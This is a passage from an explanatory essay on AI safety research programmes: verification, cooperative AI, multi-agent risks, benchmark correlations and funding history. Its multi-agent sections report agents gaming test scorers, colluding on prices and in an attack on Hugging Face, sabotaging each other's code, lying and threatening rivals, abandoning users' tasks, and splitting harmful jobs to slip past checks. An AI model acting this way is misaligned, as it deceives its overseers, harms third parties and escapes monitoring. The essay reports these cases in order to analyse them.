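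The result reduces harm from the misuse of AI, which counts as AI safety even under the narrow definition. Verified software could also help to contain an AI system that pursues aims of its own, if developers used it for the barriers that separate the system from the internet or protect its weights from theft. Such a barrier would hold however good the system was at finding bugs, provided that the specification was right and the hardware matched the assumptions in the proof.

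Hatfield-Dodds supports building more verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI models themselves. Some advocates hope that people could avoid building general agents by using AI only as a tool to produce verified programs. He replies that explicit software will not match machine learning at everything, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Verifying software also does not stop an agent from misusing the access it has been given. For example, an AI agent with permission to send email could defraud someone through a mail program that had been proved correct.

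## Has cooperative AI, founded with safety in mind, found a use in safety work?

Cooperative AI starts from the problem that an AI agent can do exactly what its owner wants, without misusing its access, and still help produce a result its owner would hate. This can happen because the result also depends on other people's agents.

Suppose two companies each have an agent that submits jobs to a shared computing service. An agent can hold back by sending requests at a modest rate, or flood the service to get ahead in the queue. Flooding wastes capacity, so fewer jobs get done overall. The table gives the number of jobs each company completes in a day.

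| | Agent B holds back | Agent B floods |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A holds back | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 2, B: 10 |
| Agent A floods | A: 10, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 |

If B holds back, A completes 10 jobs by flooding and 8 by holding back. If B floods, A completes 4 by flooding and 2 by holding back. So A serves its owner best by flooding, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Two faithful agents will therefore both flood, and each company will complete 4 jobs instead of the 8 it would have completed if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

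Aligning either agent more closely with its owner does not help, because a perfectly faithful agent would follow the same reasoning. An owner who orders restraint while the other agent floods gets only 2 jobs done. The remedy has to change the agents' shared situation. For example, the service could charge the equivalent of three jobs a day for flooding. Flooding would then bring 7 jobs instead of 10 if the other agent held back, and 1 instead of 4 if it flooded too, so both agents would do best to hold back.

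Agents that meet repeatedly can also deter each other from flooding. Suppose each agent holds back until the other floods, then floods every day after that. After each day, they meet again with probability p. Against such an opponent, an agent that always holds back expects 8/(1 − p) jobs in total, and one that floods from the start expects 10 + 4p/(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good if p is one third or more. But if each agent expects the other to flood every day, flooding is still the best response, however long they keep meeting.

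Real agents can run into the same problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Some decision theorists think that similar agents could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by reasoning that they will probably make the same choice. When Anthropic had copies of Claude play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies did behave alike, but they all defected at the same time, even though they could talk to each other.

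Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that alignment is not enough, because capable agents that serve their owners well can produce disastrous outcomes even when the owners want nearly the same things. They accept that agents can do less to help when the owners are bitterly opposed, but they think wholly opposed interests are fairly rare.

### From game theory to a research programme

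Computer scientists began simulating groups of interacting agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the 1990s they turned to practical problems such as auctions and disaster response. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, became prominent later. Most of this research dealt with teams whose members all wanted the same thing, or with games such as Go and poker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The queue is instead what researchers call a mixed-motive situation, because the two companies' interests partly conflict and partly overlap.

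In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) tried to make cooperation a research field of its own. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, and Dafoe, then at Oxford, later joined it. They organised the field around four themes and illustrated them with self-driving cars.

- Understanding means working out what others know and want. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
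- Communication includes warning the cars behind about debris on the road, in a form that another manufacturer's software can interpret.
- Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others can rely on. One driver may make room for a car that is crossing several lanes, but only if that car will keep moving and not stay in front.
- Institutions are rules and organisations that make cooperation pay, such as a congestion charge. The fee for flooding the queue is another example.

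The paper is less focused on safety than its place in the history of AI safety might suggest. Dafoe and colleagues define the goal as helping people and machines to improve their joint welfare, and their largest example is pandemic preparedness. They treat safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as existing areas of work on beneficial AI and recommend adding cooperation. They also warn against confusing the new term with "aligned AI". Two other agendas from 2020, one by Jesse Clifton and one by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, dealt more directly with the dangers of very advanced systems.

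The connection to AI safety came largely through people. In May 2021 Dafoe and others made their case to a wider scientific audience in a comment in *Nature*, which also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million. Its prospective trustees included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Cooperative AI already had researchers inside another leading AI company before the charity was set up, and interpretability had started with similar advantages.

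### Testing agents with strangers

DeepMind continued the work by developing a way to measure cooperation. Agents that train together can learn habits that work only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite of about 85 test scenarios that put trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Joel Leibo, a co-author of the 2020 agenda, helped develop the suite.

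Each scenario combines a small game world, called the substrate, with a background population of agents that the developers have already trained. In one such world, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but everyone would rather pick apples. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents under test may practise in the world beforehand but do not meet the background population until the test. A poor score therefore reflects difficulty with unfamiliar agents rather than an unfamiliar game. According to the 2021 paper, success seems to require understanding trust, generosity and forgiveness, as well as stubbornness and deception.

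These agents moved around simple grids and could not talk. Google DeepMind's Concordia software runs the same kind of test in words. A language model acts as game master, describing the scene to each agent and deciding what happens when the agents act. In 2024 the company and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a contest based on Concordia at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents, in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

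All the teams had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. They wrote the code around it, which could, for instance, give an agent a memory or do its arithmetic. The agents faced five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Copies of a team's agent were the majority in some scenarios and had to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, while in others a single agent had to fit in with a group that already had its own conventions.

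The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in a scenario, to 1, the best possible. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that the organisers called "rational", and most did about as well or worse. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

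These scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies sell in late 2026. Gemma 2 was small even by the standards of 2024, and it sometimes produced text irrelevant to the task. Several teams also found that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The contest's more lasting contribution is its method, which anyone could apply to a stronger model.

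### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks, by Hammond and colleagues, moved the programme closer to AI safety. Its more than 40 authors include Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and staff of Google DeepMind. The report focuses on how groups of agents could cause harm, and it sorts failures by the agents' objectives and whether their cooperation is desirable.

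| Failure | The agents' goals | Is cooperation desirable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars block an ambulance because they follow different rules |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Yes | Fishing agents empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | The same or overlapping | No | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

Hammond and colleagues produced the ambulance case themselves by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each copy learned its rule correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

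The other two examples come from earlier research. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues put language models in charge of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits, and the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and economists found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed.

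The distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion affects what researchers should work on. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a selfish or harmful plan.

Anthropic's experiments with Claude support the first expectation. Researchers divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents so that the information they all had in common pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of the newest model tested, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

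Agents also colluded easily in a simulated market, where Anthropic told between three and eight of them to maximise their own profits and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other's prices to the penny.

Some plans for aligning a single system rely on other AI models to check it, and collusion threatens these plans too. FAR.AI had warned that the system might learn to exploit its checker. Hammond and colleagues add that the checker might collude with the system, and they found very little research on whether existing safety schemes could withstand such collusion.

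### Is it needed, and is it safe?

Critics can argue that companies will make their agents cooperative without help from a charity. Customers don't want to pay for agents that overwrite each other's work, and Anthropic's results suggest that newer models already coordinate better. The Cooperative AI Foundation and several other funders accept part of this argument in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, their 2026 call for research proposals. They expect market forces to solve some of the problems and ask whether applicants have chosen one that commercial interests are unlikely to solve.

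Hammond and colleagues suggest where companies will leave gaps. A company earns money from protocols that let its agents talk to other agents, but it may invest too little in monitoring and incident reporting, which mostly benefit others. They also give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user and the company benefit, but the restaurants lose business. This is a good answer, but if companies will solve most miscoordination for their own reasons, the case for charitable funding is limited to conflict and collusion.

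A more troubling objection is that the research might teach agents skills they could use against people. Dafoe and colleagues raised this themselves in 2020. A group can cooperate to exclude outsiders, and an agent that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. Persuasion, the skill that best distinguished the top Concordia agents from the baseline, is also useful for manipulation. The contest mostly rewarded persuasion in situations where everyone could gain, so it provides little evidence about how the same agents would behave if they could gain by making someone else worse off.

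Advocates respond by studying the harmful uses along with the good ones, and Hammond and colleagues made collusion one of their three main categories. That is sensible, but it does not make the helpful skills easier to separate from the harmful ones. An agent that can work out what a stranger wants and propose a deal can do so in a peace negotiation or a price-fixing ring. The difference is who else the deal affects, and an agent may have no reason to consider them.

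Others would put the alignment of single systems first. If nobody can make an agent reliably pursue its owner's goals, there may be little point in studying how faithful agents bargain with each other. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the single-agent problem is simpler and still far from solved, and give this as one reason the multi-agent problem has received so little attention. They reply that companies are already putting agents into shared environments, where errors tolerable in one agent can build up across many. This justifies some multi-agent research now, but it does not establish how much. Someone who expects a single misaligned system to cause the first catastrophe could still reasonably give it a small share of safety research.

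Being faithful can also conflict with being cooperative. Anthropic asked three Claude agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, far more than with older models, though sometimes only after one agent had shut out the others.

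In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three versions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. This was better than sabotage, but two users did not get what they had asked for, and no person had agreed to the contest. In many of the other truces, the agents asked a human to decide, which is slower but leaves the choice with the people whose goals conflict.

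### What happened when agents worked in large groups

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated without permission while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on tasks that each was supposed to attempt alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices to investigate, along with one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through a shared system and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were so many records that the researchers had to rely heavily on AI tools to read them, and the tools often made mistakes.

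Many of the agents had been stuck on tasks made impossible by errors in the test, and they aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them. Judged by the four themes of 2020, they cooperated well. They shared what they had learned, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They developed conventions for pausing or vetoing work, and some ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR concluded that the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone.

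In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was collusion. It gives advocates of cooperative AI strong evidence that groups of agents can be dangerous in ways that tests of single agents miss. But it is awkward for the part of the programme that aims to make agents better at cooperating, because these agents could already cooperate without help.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports OpenAI's view that one important cause was training agents to work as assistants under another agent's direction, which made them more likely to defer to other agents. Companies train agents this way so that they can handle larger tasks. Commercial incentives had therefore led to cooperation, as the critics predicted, but the agents also cooperated where OpenAI did not want them to.

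Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation and so has a stake in the subject, but he is careful not to overstate what the incident proves. The agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so misalignment in individual agents may have come first and then been made worse by the group. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented much of the damage, and neither depends on cooperative AI. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

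A Google DeepMind experiment had a more mixed result. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the company gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and knowledge of it spread within 27 minutes. 14 per cent of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating. Anderson knew of no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents had tried to report or stop the attack. The models and tasks were different, so the contrast is hard to explain, but the Gemini result suggests that a group of agents can provide some of its own safeguards. Cooperative AI researchers are well placed to study what makes agents enforce a rule against their peers, a skill that the Concordia agents mostly lacked.

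### New demand, but for which methods?

Interest in multi-agent safety was growing before the attack. On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million with the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and others. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's research on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that agents which take instructions from other agents create a whole new class of risk. The attack came a month too late to have caused this decision. The spread of agents as commercial products is a likelier cause, since Google had made them the centrepiece of its developer conference in May.

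Two of the fund's four priorities resemble parts of the 2020 agenda: realistic environments for testing groups of agents, and secure systems for identity, reputation and commitment, which would help agents decide whom to trust. The other two, understanding how networks of agents fail and monitoring them in use, are closer to Hammond's concerns than to Dafoe's original goal of improving joint welfare.

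Governments have begun to ask for similar work. In August, Australia's AI Safety Institute published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with agents elsewhere. Three days later, Anthropic published experiments with groups of Claude agents by its Frontier Red Team, which also works on formal verification. The team ends its report by calling for better environments and social systems for agents. It describes these as open problems in interaction and mechanism design, the branch of game theory concerned with writing rules that lead self-interested players to good outcomes.

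Developers have so far taken up the programme's questions more than its techniques. Those techniques include learning agents that reward others for cooperating, or that anticipate how their own behaviour will change what others learn. When Hammond and colleagues reviewed these methods in early 2025, researchers had tried them mainly in simple games and had not really transferred them to language models. The Singapore agenda noted much the same gap in 2026.

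Multi-agent tests were also rare in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Such tests can expose harm that monitoring one agent at a time could miss. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude to split harmful jobs into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other Claude agents, so each piece could pass a check that the whole job would have failed.

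In Vending-Bench Arena, a multi-agent test, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents and to other training specific to business tasks. When Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. If the Arena results prompted that change, the test has influenced how a developer trains a frontier model.

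## What did advocates and funders expect, and where did the money go?

In 2020 Andrew Critch scored ten existing research areas out of ten on how much a contribution to each would help prevent AI from causing a disaster as bad as human extinction. He had just co-written one of the agendas on the dangers of many interacting AI systems. He also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015 and was in 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective, but few advocates have stated their expectations so precisely in advance.

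### Two sets of scores

Critch thought technical research helps mainly by making regulation possible. A government can more easily require something of AI companies once researchers have shown it is feasible. On this reasoning, he gave interpretability 8 out of 10. It would let developers judge their own systems, help outsiders hold developers to account, and make it easier for rival institutions to trust each other's AI.

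He gave 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training. Companies need this to sell products, so he expected them to pay for it anyway. He gave 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of cooperative AI, because he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines. Within that field, he most liked work on cooperation between separately trained agents, though he warned that it could also help machines collude and leave people out.

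In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author rated a different list of areas on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how easily researchers could make progress), each on a scale from one to three.

| Area | Critch: helpfulness | Critch: neglect in 2020, then 2030 | Hendrycks: importance, neglectedness, tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability or transparency | 8/10 | 6, then 2 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 3, then 1 | No score |
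| Adversarial robustness | No score | No score | 3, 1, 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4, then 0 | No score |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 5, then 4 | No score |
| Cooperative AI | No score | No score | 3, 3, 1 |
| Formal verification | No score | No score | No score |

Neither list scored formal verification, which the 2015 priorities had put first at least five years earlier. Hendrycks briefly discussed a related idea, deriving guarantees about a model's behaviour from its weights. Critch did not score adversarial robustness either. He gave 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns changed conditions rather than an attacker, so the score does not cover jailbreaks. His reason for the score, that companies would do the work anyway, might well apply to work on jailbreaks too.

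Cooperative AI falls into two of Critch's areas. The first is multi-agent reinforcement learning, which includes training agents in game worlds like those of Melting Pot, and he gave it a low score. The second is computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, which he gave a 7. He took it to include mechanism design, which Anthropic's researchers called for in 2026 after watching their agents fight over a shared program. His scores therefore favoured writing rules for agents over training agents to cooperate well.

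The two lists disagree most sharply about how neglected interpretability was. Critch judged neglect relative to an area's value, and he thought interpretability's value was high. Hendrycks and his co-author pointed to its large community and many funders. They also gave it the lowest mark for tractability, because its researchers had set goals and not met them. They listed further criticisms of the field without necessarily agreeing with them, including that DARPA had spent several tens of millions of dollars on it without solid results, that it lacked metrics, and that researchers who cared about deception or hidden triggers could work on detecting those directly.

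### Would robustness research only bring releases forward?

Critch's low rating for robustness depends on the assumption that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Research that improves reliability would then bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Paul Christiano, who had worked on both alignment and adversarial examples, questioned this assumption in the comments on Critch's post. He thought companies probably weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

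Suppose a system starts with 4 points for reliability and 2 for speed, and gains one point a year on each. A research advance adds 2 points to its starting reliability.

| Company's rule for release | Without the advance | With the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability must reach 6 | After two years, with reliability 6 | At once, with reliability 6 |
| Reliability and speed must add up to 10 | After two years, with reliability 6 | After one year, with reliability 7 |

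Under Christiano's rule, the research still hastens the release, but the public gets a more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that one can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. Anthropic's later policy of requiring strong safeguards before releasing models with dangerous knowledge looks more like Critch's threshold, and better classifiers presumably helped the company release sooner. But a company is more likely to adopt such a rule, and to keep it under commercial pressure, if researchers have found a way to meet it. Critch used this argument to support funding interpretability, and it also applies to robustness.

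Christiano also used one of Critch's calculations against him. Suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times and each one has the same probability p of being safe. To be even 55 per cent sure that none of them ends in disaster, p must satisfy

p^1,000,000 = 0.55

which makes p about 99.99994 per cent. Critch asked how anyone could know that an operation was this safe after it had gone well 1,000 times in a controlled setting, when the setting keeps changing. Christiano answered that this is basically the question robustness research tries to answer. Critch had acknowledged the link, but counted it only towards the area's educational value, which he put at 4 out of 10. It is hard to see why an area that addresses so demanding a requirement should score 1 for helpfulness, unless one is confident that companies will meet the requirement unprompted.

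Another commenter, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, doubted the high mark for interpretability. Regulators already require such companies to document each step of development and submit to audits, and can keep a product off the market if the process is inadequate. The commenter argued that regulators could demand the same of AI companies before anyone understands neural networks.

### The forecasts six years later

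Critch's forecasts run to 2030, but two of them already look accurate. One was that interpretability would become much less neglected as companies found that they needed it to develop their products. Interpretability has become popular, and several frontier developers have teams working on it. But his reason was only partly right, because companies built far more capable models without understanding them, and the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind now justify their work largely by pointing to safety problems.

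Critch forecast that the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning would fall to zero and that the field would not become more concerned with society's interests as it grew. Companies now train agents to work together on larger tasks, but multi-agent tests are still rare in system cards. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to the collusion Critch had feared. This doesn't show that his rating of 2 out of 10 for the field was too low, because he had expected the danger to come partly from progress in the field.

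### Should safety research be separate from general capability?

Critch's view of robustness is one case of a wider argument about what safety funders should pay for. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies will reduce it anyway, and a charity that pays for the same work adds little. The work may do harm if it also makes models more capable in general and so brings other dangers closer. On this view, funders should look for research that improves safety more than it improves AI as a whole. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated statement of what he wanted to fund, lists this "differential progress" as a criterion.

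People had mostly applied the criterion by intuition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure it with a three-step method in *Safetywashing*, a study from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale.
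2. They combined the 12 scores into a single capability score, choosing the weights that captured as much as possible of the difference between models. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

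The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. When no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and exactly opposite ones give −100 per cent. The capability tests agreed with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from one more capability test. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent low.

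About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. Adversarial robustness split in two.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that earlier models got wrong | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions about text, chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
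| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| GCG | A string of characters found by automated search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that users wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| PGD | Small changes to an image found by automated search | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks wrote in 2022 that general capability barely helps with adversarial robustness. He was right about attacks that search for a weakness, but wrong about fixed collections of hard examples, which stop being difficult for newer models. The result for attacks also counts against the assumption, once common in AI safety, that robustness would improve as systems did. On this evidence, research on jailbreaks was a good use of safety money in 2024, but collections of tricky photographs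 were not.

The negative figures do not show that making a given model more capable makes it easier to jailbreak. A weak model may fail to give a useful harmful answer because it doesn't know enough, and a test of harmful answers can count that failure as safety. The models also came from companies that had put different amounts of effort into refusals.

A bigger limitation is that the study measured only one of the four programmes, adversarial robustness. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, and they did not test formal verification or cooperation between agents. The claim that research in those three areas improves safety separately from capability still rested on the kind of verbal argument they consider unreliable.

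### Later tests of the correlations

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, revisited the question using benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success in ordinary customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models thus tended to perform ordinary tasks better but were not reliably safer, much as Ren and colleagues had found.

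When Wang and colleagues expanded their sample to about 40 models, the jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 and the one for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, though neither change was large enough to rule out chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to 18. A funder who relied on the first few models tested could easily have backed the wrong work.

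The choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of models. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are safe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that raise an alarm). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

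F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all of them could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. F1 correlated at 0.76 with factual knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. Whether the benchmark appears to test capability therefore depends on how the answers are combined into a score.

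*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) shows how language models that plan a robot's actions can score higher on safety without becoming much more cautious. It treats the share of plans that are safe as roughly the share that would work multiplied by the share of workable plans that avoid danger. Suppose a small model makes workable plans 40 per cent of the time and a larger one 80 per cent, and half of each model's workable plans are safe. Their safety scores are then 20 and 40 per cent, although the larger model is no more careful. Among 18 open models, safety awareness improved with size at only about a sixth of the rate of planning ability, and most of the gain in safe plans came from better planning.

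This supports funding safety work whose benefits companies would not get automatically from larger models, but it is a weaker guide to which programme to fund. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that most studies of how safety changes with scale compare only two to five model sizes or mix unrelated families of models, and that they define safety differently. Companies' choices can also change the correlations. Wang and colleagues found that similarly capable models from different companies differed in safety. If the richest developers put the best safeguards on their most capable models, robustness will start to correlate with capability, and an observer might conclude that robustness improves without dedicated work when companies are spending heavily on it.

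### A dated record of the money

Philanthropic funding for AI safety began on a small scale. In July 2015, Tegmark announced the first grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded (*And the winners are…*, 2015). Reviewers had picked 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million over three years, an average of less than $200,000 each. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for the wider programme, and Open Philanthropy, which later became the best-known funder of AI safety, recommended a further $1,186,000.

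The 2015 grants went to a wide range of projects. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) describes one that aimed to build a system that could explain its decisions to people. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, and $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Whatever share verification received did not keep the subject prominent.

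Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which abergal (2021) posted as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, was more selective. It named four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Adversarial robustness, formal verification and cooperative AI did not have their own headings. Under interpretability, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited work on matching small structures in a network to algorithms that people can understand, and on neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in extending mechanistic interpretability to larger models.

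Open Philanthropy awarded $15,700,072 from this call. Five of the recipients were interpretability researchers, all at universities: Northeastern, Concordia, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto.

The directions the call named fit poorly with the argument about capability. Ren and colleagues later found that benchmarks for truthfulness and for helping people supervise AI had correlations with capability of 78 to 89 per cent, while jailbreaks, which the call had not named, were a problem separate from capability. These results apply to particular benchmarks rather than whole fields, so a grantee could still have studied honesty separately from accuracy. But a funder with this evidence in 2021 would probably have given robustness its own heading.

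The table lists these grants alongside the other main sources of money for the four research programmes, including government programmes with purposes wider than AI safety.

| Date | Funder and purpose | Where the programme stood |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute: about $7 million for keeping AI beneficial | An open letter had just put verification first |
| From 2016 | DARPA: several tens of millions of dollars for explainable AI | Olah was already studying image networks at Google |
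| 2019 | DARPA: a programme to defend machine learning against deception | Adversarial robustness was a large academic field with few ties to AI safety |
| 2021 | Cooperative AI Foundation: an initial commitment of $15 million | The founding agenda was a few months old, and most of its authors worked at DeepMind |
| 2021 call | Open Philanthropy: $15.7 million across four directions, including interpretability | Interpretability already had staff at leading AI companies |
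| 2023 | US National Science Foundation, with Open Philanthropy: research on the safety of systems that learn | Jailbreaks of chatbots had just become a public problem |
| From 2024 | ARIA: £59 million for guaranteed safe AI | The main proposal appeared the same year |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy: a call naming adversarial machine learning and model transparency, among others | Anthropic had built classifiers against jailbreaks |
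| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and partners: a call that included interpretability and game theory | Interpretability was well established, while cooperative AI was little used by developers |
| 2025 | Venture investors and Anthropic: a stake in Goodfire, the interpretability company | Anthropic had run its own interpretability team for four years |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind and partners: up to $10 million for multi-agent safety | Agents had become commercial products |

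Cooperative AI attracted a surprising amount of funding. Its founding commitment was almost as large as the total Open Philanthropy awarded across four research directions from the 2021 call. A year later, Hendrycks still gave it the top mark for neglectedness because few researchers were working on it. Funding can grow faster than the number of people who know how to use it. He also thought that meaningful research on groups of learning agents was especially difficult at the time.

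By late 2025 the sums were much larger. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. The figure is not broken down by research programme, so it does not show how much any of the four received.

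### Did the money come first?

The 2021 call came too late to explain how interpretability became part of AI safety. Olah had by then worked on interpretability at three companies, and Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the call, say that he also wrote its text on the subject. The funder was asking the programme's best-known founder what to fund, so the programme's connection to AI safety already existed. The grants could still bring in university researchers who had not been part of the programme.

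Earlier, more general funding for AI companies may have mattered more. Open Philanthropy made a large general grant to OpenAI in 2017, the year before Olah moved there. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was among Anthropic's first investors in 2021. Neither payment was specifically for interpretability, but both helped support companies where people worried about AI risk could hire whom they liked. Funding could therefore have helped interpretability become part of AI safety without appearing in any list of interpretability grants.

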